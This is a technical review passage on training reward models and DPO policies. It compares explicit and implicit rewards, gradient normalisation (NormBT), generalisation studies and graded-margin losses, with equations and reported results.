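A reward model starts out as a language model, and training it to give scores can damage what it already knows. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, counter this by keeping the layer that predicts tokens and training it alongside the score layer. Both layers read the same hidden states. The total loss is

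$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{text}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{text}}$ is a loss for generating text. They tried the DPO loss, a version without the reference policy, and a loss that only raises the probability of the chosen answer. The last is the simplest and worked best with limited data.

The gains were largest on unfamiliar data. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source rose from 68.8% to 71.5%. Accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rose from 70.3% to 78.7%. Policies trained by PPO against the plain reward models soon began to score lower on a larger "gold" reward model, while those trained against the regularised models kept improving.

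A policy already keeps its text-generation layer, so DPO needs no change to preserve it. The literal counterpart of the regulariser is an added loss on the chosen answers, and Yang and colleagues point out that other researchers had already used the adversarial objective behind their method to improve DPO. The added loss has a different effect in DPO because it acts directly on the probabilities with which the policy writes answers. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained models with DPO and several related methods on a summarisation dataset. Plain DPO made the chosen answers less likely, while the methods that explicitly rewarded their probability made them more likely. Success in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the regulariser will help DPO, where it addresses a different problem.

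Ensembles are another common improvement. Yang and colleagues found that combining three reward models gave better accuracy than a single plain one in most of their tests. Averaging the implicit rewards of $k$ policies also works as a way to rank answers:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log\frac{\big(\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)\big)^{1/k}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

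The matching policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the $k$ models assign to it. Generating an answer from this policy requires running all $k$ models for every token, and normalising one token at a time only approximates the policy.

Taking the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average fails the reward-difference test. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 3. The lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the second answer wins. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change the difference between them, but the lowest scores become 2 and 1, so the first answer wins.

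Weight averaging, which merges several trained networks by averaging their parameters, can be applied to DPO without modification, because it produces a single network of the same shape for both reward models and policies. Experiments are needed to determine whether the merged policy is better.

### Error and sensitivity

Even when a loss carries over unchanged, its training updates can differ. Let $d$ be the reward difference, explicit or implicit. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is

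$$\nabla L = -\,\sigma(-d)\,\nabla d$$

The factor $\sigma(-d)$ is the error, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order. It is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair and close to 0 for a clearly correct one. The other factor, $\nabla d$, describes how the reward difference changes with small changes in the parameters, and its length is the pair's sensitivity. Two pairs with the same error can therefore produce updates of very different sizes if their sensitivities differ.

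In a reward model, the score layer computes $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the answer. The gradient of the reward difference with respect to $w$ is $h_w - h_l$, so the sensitivity at this layer equals the distance between the two answers' final representations. For the layers below, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound proportional to the same distance, but they assume that answers with similar representations also respond similarly to parameter changes, which isn't guaranteed. Their measurements are better evidence. The correlation between this distance and the full sensitivity was 0.93 for one model, and for another it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 a little later.

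DPO has no single final representation to compare. Its gradient, as Yuan and colleagues also write it, contains the difference between the gradients of two log-probabilities, and each log-probability is a sum over tokens. At position $t$ the output layer multiplies a hidden state $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ and turns the result into a vector of token probabilities $p_t$. Let $e_{y_t}$ be a vector with a 1 for the token that actually appears and 0 elsewhere. Then

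$$\nabla_W d = \beta\left[\sum_{t}\big(e_{y_{w,t}} - p_{w,t}\big)h_{w,t}^{\top} \;-\; \sum_{t}\big(e_{y_{l,t}} - p_{l,t}\big)h_{l,t}^{\top}\right]$$

The answers "The function returns 7." and "The function returns 8." have the same tokens up to the digit, so their hidden states and probabilities are also the same up to there. Every term for this prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. At the digit, the hidden state and the probabilities still match but the tokens differ, which leaves $\beta(e_7 - e_8)h^{\top}$. This term has length $\sqrt{2}\,\beta\,\lVert h\rVert$, however similar the two answers are in meaning. The full stop that follows is the same token in both answers, but its terms no longer cancel exactly because the preceding text differs.

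A reward model might give these two answers almost the same final representation, and the pair would then barely affect its score layer. In DPO, the differing token normally keeps the sensitivity well above zero, unless later terms offset it.

DPO has its own imbalance, which depends on how much text differs and how predictable that text is. A token to which the policy gave probability $p$ contributes a term of length between $(1-p)$ and $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$ times $\beta\lVert h\rVert$, so near-certain tokens contribute little. Suppose two unrelated answers have 200 tokens each, and each token's term has length $0.5\,\beta\lVert h\rVert$. If the terms point in unrelated directions, they add up like the steps of a random walk, and their sum has length about $0.5 \times \sqrt{400} = 10$ times $\beta\lVert h\rVert$. This is about seven times the sensitivity of the pair that differs in one digit.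 Real terms are partly aligned, so this is only a rough estimate.

At the start of DPO every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has an error of 0.5, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also notes. The relative size of the first updates therefore depends only on sensitivity. The errors then separate slowly. A pair's error is still 0.38 when its reward difference reaches 0.5. A reward model begins in nearly the same state, with small random rewards and errors near 0.5.

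The effect of answer similarity in DPO depends on the data. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses the case in which the gradients of the two log-probabilities have nearly equal length and are nearly at right angles. The sensitivity is then $\sqrt{2}$ times their common length, regardless of how similar the answers are. However, when Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 on short sentiment labels such as "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", they found that the shared word after the differing one made the two gradients point in similar directions. Longer shared endings made the gradients even more similar.

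### NormBT

Xie and colleagues consider the link between distance and update size a defect in reward-model training. A correct program and a copy with one wrong variable can have nearly the same representation, so the pair produces a weak update even if the model ranks the two programs wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so they produce a strong update even when the model already ranks them correctly. On RewardBench, pairs in the reasoning category had the smallest distances and average gradients.

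Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

$$L = -\,\tilde{w}\,\log\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \tilde{w} = \frac{\mu}{\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert + \epsilon}$$

$\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats $\tilde{w}$ as a fixed number, so the model can't lower the loss by moving representations to change the weight. $\mu$ is a moving average of the distance, which after each batch becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average. Without $\mu$, the size of all updates would drift as representations drift during training.

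The table shows the length of the gradient at the score layer, ignoring $\epsilon$, for two pairs with distances of 1 and 10 and with $\mu$ set to 5.5. Both pairs have an error of 0.5 except in the last two rows, where the close pair is misranked by 1 and the distant pair is ranked correctly by 1.

| Pair | Error | Bradley-Terry gradient | NormBT weight | NormBT gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 2.75 |
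| Distance 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| Distance 1, misranked | 0.73 | 0.73 | 5.50 | 4.02 |
| Distance 10, correct | 0.27 | 2.69 | 0.55 | 1.48 |

With plain Bradley-Terry, the pair the model already ranks correctly has 3.7 times as much influence as the one it gets wrong. NormBT reverses this ratio.

Pair weights, like changes in how often each pair occurs, do not change what a flexible reward model eventually learns from plenty of labels. NormBT can therefore help only when training is short, labels are few or the model is restricted. Xie and colleagues trained for one pass over 80,000 pairs, so the weights could have affected their results.

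They trained two base models on two datasets and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and dataset | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
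| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

Most of the improvement is in reasoning, as the explanation predicts. In the last setting, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. Xie and colleagues also found that, where the two kinds of Gemma reward model disagreed, NormBT's extra correct rankings were mostly on close pairs. Versions of Bradley-Terry with margins or label smoothing gave no consistent gain, but adding NormBT improved each of them.

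To check that the result wasn't luck, they repeated the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs. The average rose by 1.46 points (±0.61) and reasoning by 5.16 (±2.13). If these ranges are standard errors, as in the accompanying plot, both gains are about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence for a modest effect. On the harder RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores about 25%, one NormBT model scored 34.2% and its Bradley-Terry counterpart 30.1%.

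Some of the gain may come simply from limiting the size of updates. Gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps each update, raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0% in the first setting, about half the gain from NormBT. Removing the moving average lowered the overall score to 67.8%, well below plain Bradley-Terry. But removing it also changes the size of every update, which matters a lot with the simple gradient-descent optimiser used in these experiments, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of drift.

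Xie and colleagues came closest to measuring policy quality in a best-of-n test. For 1,000 prompts, smaller reward models selected from up to about 400 sampled answers, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the selections. NormBT's selections scored higher than those of every Bradley-Terry baseline. The scoring model was trained on the full dataset from which the smaller models' training pairs came, so it may share their biases. Xie and colleagues report no DPO experiment and leave full policy training by reinforcement learning to later work.

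### What a DPO version would have to normalise

NormBT passes the reward-difference test, since adding a constant to both rewards changes neither the reward difference nor the hidden states. But copying its formula into DPO would be a mistake, because the hidden state at the end of a policy's answer is used only to predict what comes next. The distance between two of these states therefore doesn't measure how sensitive the answers' log-probabilities are.

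The quantity to divide by is the length of $\nabla d$, summed over all the tokens that differ or follow a difference. Computing it for the whole network takes extra work for each pair, because ordinary training produces only the gradient of the whole batch. The output layer offers a cheaper substitute, as the score layer does in NormBT. Write $u_t = e_{y_t} - p_t$, and let $a_t$ be +1 for tokens of the chosen answer and −1 for tokens of the rejected one. Then

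$$\lVert\nabla_W d\rVert^2 = \beta^2 \sum_{s}\sum_{t} a_s a_t\,(u_s\cdot u_t)\,(h_s\cdot h_t)$$

The sums run over the tokens of both answers and can leave out the shared prefix. A DPO version of NormBT would weight each pair by the moving average of this length divided by the pair's own value. Beta cancels because it appears in both the average and the pair's value. For two 500-token answers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the double sum needs about 130 billion multiplications, roughly 2% of the number an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process both answers once. Someone would first have to check that the output layer's sensitivity tracks that of the whole policy, as Xie and colleagues did for reward models.

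Nobody appears to have published this version as of October 2026, although several methods come close:

- Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024 and *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes, also multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that training treats as fixed. Its weights favour answers that the current policy is likely to write, whatever their sensitivity.
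- Yuan and colleagues propose balancing the two answers within a pair, so that the chosen and rejected gradients have equal length. This doesn't equalise different pairs. If both gradients have length 1, their difference has length 1.41 when they are at right angles but only 0.14 when their cosine similarity is 0.99.
- *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token of the rejected answer its own weight, which changes the sensitivity within an answer.
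- *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) divides the gradient by beta, which rescales every pair alike.

Normalisation may also help less in DPO, or even do harm, because NormBT gives more weight to pairs of similar answers, and DPO tends to make the chosen answer in these pairs less likely. In the GPT-2 experiment, the chosen answer's probability rose only when the two answers were single tokens, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. Yuan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each position has its own free parameters. In that model, one DPO step raises the probability of the chosen token where the answers differ but lowers the probability of the shared tokens after it. A larger weight on such a pair would speed up both changes. A fall in both scores does no damage in a reward model, so any such problem in DPO would not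 show up in NormBT's results.

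## How a language model trained with the same loss ranks differently from a reward model

A reward model and a language model trained with direct preference optimisation differ in how well they rank new answers, even when both start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss. Computing the reward from token probabilities instead of from the final hidden state is enough to cause this difference. The proof that the two methods reach the same policy assumes that the reward model's explicit reward and the language model's implicit reward can match, but in practice they don't.

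Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each of three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on one of three preference datasets, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO. They then measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three models.

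| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On familiar data, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward are about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts alone, by testing summarisation models on news articles instead of Reddit posts, and the answers alone, by having Llama 3 models write new answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. Across all five settings, the implicit reward was on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the explicit model under distribution shift, and 7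 points less accurate at worst.

There were exceptions. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward scored 73.6% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, while the explicit reward model scored 62.0%. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit one 83.0%. The training runs also differed, because Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately and ended up with one pass over the data for reward models and two for DPO.

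### What one update does to other answers

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, look for the cause in a single training update. Suppose the model takes one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a pair whose reward difference is $d$. They calculate how much this step changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$, which may belong to another prompt. To keep the algebra manageable they hold the hidden states fixed, so that only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model the change is

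$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\,\sigma(-d)\;\bar h\cdot(h_w - h_l)$$

The other answer's reward rises if its final hidden state $\bar h$ is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's. The answers' words don't appear in the formula, and hidden states in a pretrained model tend to encode meaning, so an answer that expresses the chosen answer's meaning in different words should benefit too.

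For an implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\,\sigma(-d)\,\beta^2\left[\sum_{s,t}(\bar u_s\cdot u_{w,t})(\bar h_s\cdot h_{w,t}) - \sum_{s,t}(\bar u_s\cdot u_{l,t})(\bar h_s\cdot h_{l,t})\right]$$

As in the previous section, $u_t = e_{y_t} - p_t$ is the difference between the token that appears and the probabilities the policy gave to all tokens. The sums compare every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the hidden states by a second factor, which depends on the tokens:

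$$\bar u_s\cdot u_t = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_s = y_t] - p_t(\bar y_s) - \bar p_s(y_t) + \bar p_s\cdot p_t$$

This factor is positive when the two tokens are the same. When they differ, it can be negative, and it tends to be most negative when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Raising the probability of one synonym lowers the probability of the others, and the effect is stronger when the contexts are more similar.

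For example, a prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and the training pair has "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one. The probabilities and hidden states below are invented. The two columns of changes have different units, so only the signs and the proportions within a column matter.

| Answer | Probability | Change in implicit reward | Final hidden state | Change in explicit reward |
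|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | +0.9 | (1.0, 0.2) | +2.0 |
| Sure | 20% | −0.1 | (0.8, 0.3) | +1.6 |
| No | 30% | −1.1 | (−1.0, 0.2) | −2.0 |
| Nope | 10% | −0.1 | (−0.9, 0.1) | −1.8 |

The explicit reward model learns about "Sure" and "Nope" without having seen either. With the implicit reward, raising "Yes" lowers "Sure" by 0.3 and lowering "No" raises it by 0.2, so "Sure" ends up 0.1 lower even though it means the same as the chosen answer. "Nope" falls by the same amount, so the update doesn't change the order of "Sure" and "Nope".

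Razin and colleagues prove this for the case where every answer is a single token and the hidden states stay fixed. The implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens is then exactly 50% throughout training (counting a tie as half), however well the hidden states are organised. An explicit reward model trained on the same data eventually ranks an unseen pair correctly if the widest-margin dividing line between chosen and rejected hidden states ranks it correctly. This may be true of all the unseen pairs.

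### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first tested the prediction on a simple task, this time training all the parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers were four stock phrases of agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers were four of disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". After training, both kinds of reward ranked these phrases perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward models' accuracy was still 100%, while that of the implicit rewards was about 2%.

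An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, probably in part because of the wording. Both new phrases of agreement begin with "My", as do half of the rejected phrases in the training data, while neither new phrase of disagreement does. DPO would have learned to make "My" a less likely first word. The failure is still of the predicted kind, since the same overlap didn't mislead the explicit reward models, but paraphrases with other opening words might have given a less extreme result.

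The main experiment is more realistic. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using three random seeds per model. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. To test the models on a different subject, they used the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench and RewardMATH, a separate dataset of mathematical solutions. Each test set had 200 pairs. The last column counts the runs, out of 18, in which one kind of reward beat the other by more than a point.

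| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Runs won, explicit to implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18–0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18–0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13–2 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16–0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4–14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7–7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0–13 |

The explicit reward models scored higher on everything close to the training data, but the implicit rewards matched or beat them on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, and the paraphrase results mostly support this. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models kept 74% of their margin above the 50% expected from guessing, while the implicit rewards kept 54%.

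The translation results are harder to explain. The implicit rewards kept nearly 80% of their advantage over guessing, and the explicit reward models only about 60%, even though a French answer shares very few words with an English one and should have been the worst case for the implicit rewards. Translation preserves cues such as length and layout, which the implicit rewards may have been relying on. The explicit reward models were still more accurate in French and Spanish, but mainly because they started with a large lead in English. Razin and colleagues also attribute that lead to wording, because new answers to similar prompts always differ in surface form from the training answers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other reasons why one model might learn more from 2,000 pairs.

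Better support comes from a second set of runs, in which they trained the same models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. Both kinds of reward scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in a different form, the explicit reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. The implicit rewards had apparently learned something specific to how RewardMATH's answers look. On UltraFeedback and its variants, neither kind did better than guessing. On code, the implicit rewards were again ahead, 74.0% to 60.4%.

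Nobody has a good explanation for the advantage on code, and Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work. It is also unclear how general the advantage on unfamiliar subjects is. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, which used far more UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit version of Gemma-2B was 11 points ahead on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. The explicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' newer study may have had too little data to learn anything useful about mathematics.

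Several other explanations for the gap on familiar data look unlikely. An explicit reward model reads only the last hidden state, while an implicit reward depends on the states at every token, so Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on the average of all the states. They also trained implicit rewards without a reference policy. Neither change altered the pattern, nor did using other learning rates or values of beta.

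They also tested generative reward models, which are given a question and an answer, prompted to judge whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. On paraphrases and translations, these averaged 66.6%, almost the same as ordinary explicit reward models (66.5%) and well above implicit rewards (60.2%). So token probabilities can make good rewards, and the problem with implicit rewards seems to come from using the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

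### Whether writing is harder than checking

A rival explanation starts from the fact that a DPO policy both ranks and writes answers. In many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. If learning to rank with an implicit reward also means learning to write good answers, it should take more data or a more capable model, so an explicit reward model should rank better after the same training.

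Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank answers perfectly by implicit reward while its chance of writing a correct answer stays tiny, because implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct answer to some problem once in a billion attempts. Multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e \approx 2.7$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, every correct answer has an implicit reward 0.1 higher than every wrong one. Ranking accuracy is 100%, but the policy still needs hundreds of millions of attempts to write a correct answer. In general, a policy can reach a reward difference of $\delta$ between correct and wrong answers without raising the probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

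The theorem shows that such a policy exists, and an experiment shows that training can produce one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large graph. Razin and colleagues generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs with ten points each, and paired valid cycles with invalid orderings of the same points. With Pythia-1B, a small language model, the DPO policy's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit reward model ranked 98.0% correctly. When the same policy generated one answer for each training and test graph, none was a valid cycle.

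The 1.3-point difference amounts to two or three pairs, so the two kinds of reward effectively tied. One attempt per graph can't prove that the policy never writes a valid cycle, but the argument holds as long as success is rare. A stronger objection is that the experiment covers only one artificial task. It shows that a generation-verification gap need not harm an implicit reward's ranking, but not that it never does.

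The result is also compatible with a different claim about the same gap. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues use the gap to explain why the two-stage pipeline tends to produce better policies than DPO, arguing that a simple reward model narrows the search for a policy. They first found evidence against several other explanations, including the idea that reinforcement learning merely keeps the policy closer to its reference.

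That claim is about policy quality, and the Hamiltonian-cycle policy fits it well because it ranks almost perfectly but can't write any valid answers. Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may explain differences between policies. They add that reliance on particular words could be a second cause, since a DPO policy that learns from wording instead of meaning may write worse answers.

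### A benchmark where implicit rewards came out ahead

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, found the opposite of Lin and colleagues. In their benchmark, GPT-4o wrote most of both the chosen and the rejected answers, and the rejected ones often contain only a small error. Each answer also comes in a short, a detailed and a formatted version, so that a reward model can't succeed by favouring one style. They compared released explicit reward models with DPO policies from the Tulu 2.5 family, trained on the same four datasets.

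| Training data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward | Policy's log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward scored 2 to 5 points higher than the explicit reward model on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference policy is responsible, because accuracy fell sharply when they left it out. But they left it out only when scoring, after DPO had trained the policy with it. DPO did not train the log-probability alone, so one would expect accuracy to fall whether or not implicit rewards are any good. Similarly, Lambert and colleagues found that scoring with a similar but wrong reference model reduced accuracy on RewardBench to about the level of guessing. Neither result explains why an implicit reward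 should outperform an explicit reward model.

Razin and colleagues' findings suggest two possible reasons. First, much of RM-Bench consists of mathematics and code, where implicit rewards also did well in their study. Second, many of its pairs differ very little. In one example, two descriptions of Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word that makes one of them false, and an explicit reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Sensitivity to individual words is a weakness when a test rewords a response without changing its meaning, but it could help with pairs like this one. Nobody has tested this directly, and the comparison involves only one pair of models for each dataset.

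A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), again favours explicit reward models. Each item has four answers in different styles and a prompt that calls for one of them, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The Tulu 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs, and the DPO policy built on the same base model did so in 55.4%. They ranked the right answer first out of four 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 25%. These are also released models, not a matched pair trained for the study. Across the studies, explicit reward models have a fairly consistent advantage on general conversation, but there is no consistent winner on mathematics and code.

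### Improvements that work through hidden states

Some of the reward-model improvements in the previous section depend on how the hidden states are organised. For example, keeping the text-generation layer during reward training helped most on unfamiliar data. This fits Razin and colleagues' account, in which an explicit reward model handles new wording well only if answers with similar meanings have similar hidden states.

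The same improvement should help an implicit reward less and could even harm it. In the formula for implicit rewards, the token factor multiplies every similarity between hidden states, and for synonyms that factor is often negative. If a regulariser brought the contexts of two synonyms closer together, raising the reward of one would lower the reward of the other by more. Real training is less extreme than the one-token theorem, because the hidden states change and different answers share many words. Implicit rewards ranked 57.9% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, so some of what they learn does carry over from one wording to another. But an accuracy gain from better hidden states in a reward model is only weak evidence that DPO would gain similarly.

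This objection doesn't apply to improvements that leave the hidden states alone, such as corrected labels. It also suggests that adding paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers should help DPO more than it helps a reward model. The paraphrases would give DPO direct evidence about words that it would otherwise treat as competitors, whereas a reward model with good hidden states may already rank them correctly. None of these studies tested this. A reward model with better hidden states can still help DPO by labelling its training pairs, and Lin and colleagues found explicit rewards more useful for this than implicit ones.

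## Degrees of preference: margins, offsets and weights

The Bradley-Terry loss takes into account only which answer won, so it treats a chosen answer that corrects a dangerous mistake the same as one that reads slightly better. In many datasets, annotators also marked how much better the chosen answer was, or rated each answer separately. This grade, $m$, may be a mark (1 for "slightly better", 3 for "much better") or the gap between two ratings. Including the grade changes only how the loss uses the reward difference, so every graded loss for a reward model has a DPO version with the same formula.

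### Where the grade enters the loss

Meta's researchers trained Llama 2's reward models (2023) with a loss that subtracts the grade inside the logistic function, where it acts as a target margin. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies each pair's whole loss by the grade, and calls the result scaled Bradley-Terry. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) turns the grade into a soft target, the probability with which the model should prefer the chosen answer. This probability is $p = \sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the grade and $\gamma$ sets how fast the probability rises with it.

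In the table, $\rho$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of an answer to the reference policy's, so $\beta\rho$ is the implicit reward.

| Use of the grade | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin | $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$ | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l - m)$ |
| Pair weight | $-m\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ | $-m\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l)$ |
| Soft target | $-p\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - (1-p)\log\sigma(r_l - r_w)$ | $-p\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l) - (1-p)\log\sigma(\beta\rho_l - \beta\rho_w)$ |

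If $d$ is the reward difference, a training step pushes $d$ up with strength $\sigma(m-d)$ under the target margin, $m\,\sigma(-d)$ under the pair weight and $p - \sigma(d)$ under the soft target. The next table compares a weak preference (grade 1) with a strong one (grade 3) at $\gamma = 0.5$. A negative number means the step brings the two rewards closer together.

| Loss | Weak, $d=0$ | Strong, $d=0$ | Weak, $d=2$ | Strong, $d=2$ |
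|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Target margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Pair weight | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Soft target | 0.12 | 0.32 | −0.26 | −0.06 |

The overall size of the values in a row matters little, because the learning rate can make up for it, but the ratio between the strong and the weak pair matters more. At the start of training, the strong pair counts three times as much as the weak pair under the pair weight and 2.6 times as much under the soft target, but only 1.3 times as much under the target margin. Under the target margin, the ratio grows later in training. At a reward difference of 2, the weak pair has passed its margin and the strong pair hasn't, so the strong pair counts 2.7 times as much.

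Only the soft target's loss is lowest at a finite reward difference, $d = \gamma m$, which is 0.5 for the weak pair and 1.5 for the strong one. With one label per pair, the other two losses keep pushing the rewards apart indefinitely, as plain Bradley-Terry does. Reward models and DPO share that problem, so in theory the soft target is the most likely of these changes to help both. It also depends most on the grades being right, because it teaches the model a specific reward difference for every pair, whereas a wrong pair weight only changes how much the pair counts.

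### The scale of a margin in DPO

A reward model can easily reach a target margin of 3 because nothing fixes the scale of its scores. One of Wang and colleagues' reward models, for example, scored the answers in RewardBench from −33.5 to 2.7.

In DPO, the reward difference is beta times the difference in log-ratios, so the log-ratios must differ by $m/\beta$ for the pair to reach its margin. At a beta of 0.1, the required difference is 10 for the weak pair and 30 for the strong one. Subtracting $m$ has the same effect as replacing the reference policy, for that pair only, with one that favours the chosen answer by a further $m/\beta$ in log-probability.

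The margin formula carries over exactly from the reward model to DPO, but a small beta can remove most of its effect. Wang and colleagues' reported run of DPO with a target margin used a beta of 0.001, so a grade of 3 required a log-ratio difference of 3,000. For two answers of 350 tokens each, that means changing the probability of every token by an average factor of about 70, which ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to approach. The reward difference then stays close to zero, and the push stays close to its starting value of 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 for grades of 1, 2 and 3. This is nearly the same as plain DPO with pair weights in the ratio 1 to 1.2 to 1.3.

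### Graded labels in reward models

The evidence on reward models is mixed. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators pick the better answer in each pair and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They averaged the three most similar judgements, dropped pairs where these three still differed widely or their average was near zero, and kept 6,766 pairs for training. Xie and colleagues used both kinds of margin as baselines for NormBT. They took the grade from the difference between two ratings in Unified-Feedback, a collection that merges several public datasets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests a target margin on 31,000 role-play examples whose answers are labelled good, normal or bad.

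| Training data and base model | Plain | Target margin | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, Llama 3.1 70B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Same, starting from a helpfulness model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Unified-Feedback, Gemma 2B | 72.25 | 71.23 | 72.53 |
| Unified-Feedback, Llama 3.2 3B | 75.24 | 74.15 | 74.84 |
| Role-play, Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.5 | 64.2 | – |
| Role-play and general data, Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.3 | 67.9 | – |

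The first four rows are RewardBench averages and the last two come from a role-play test with its own scale.

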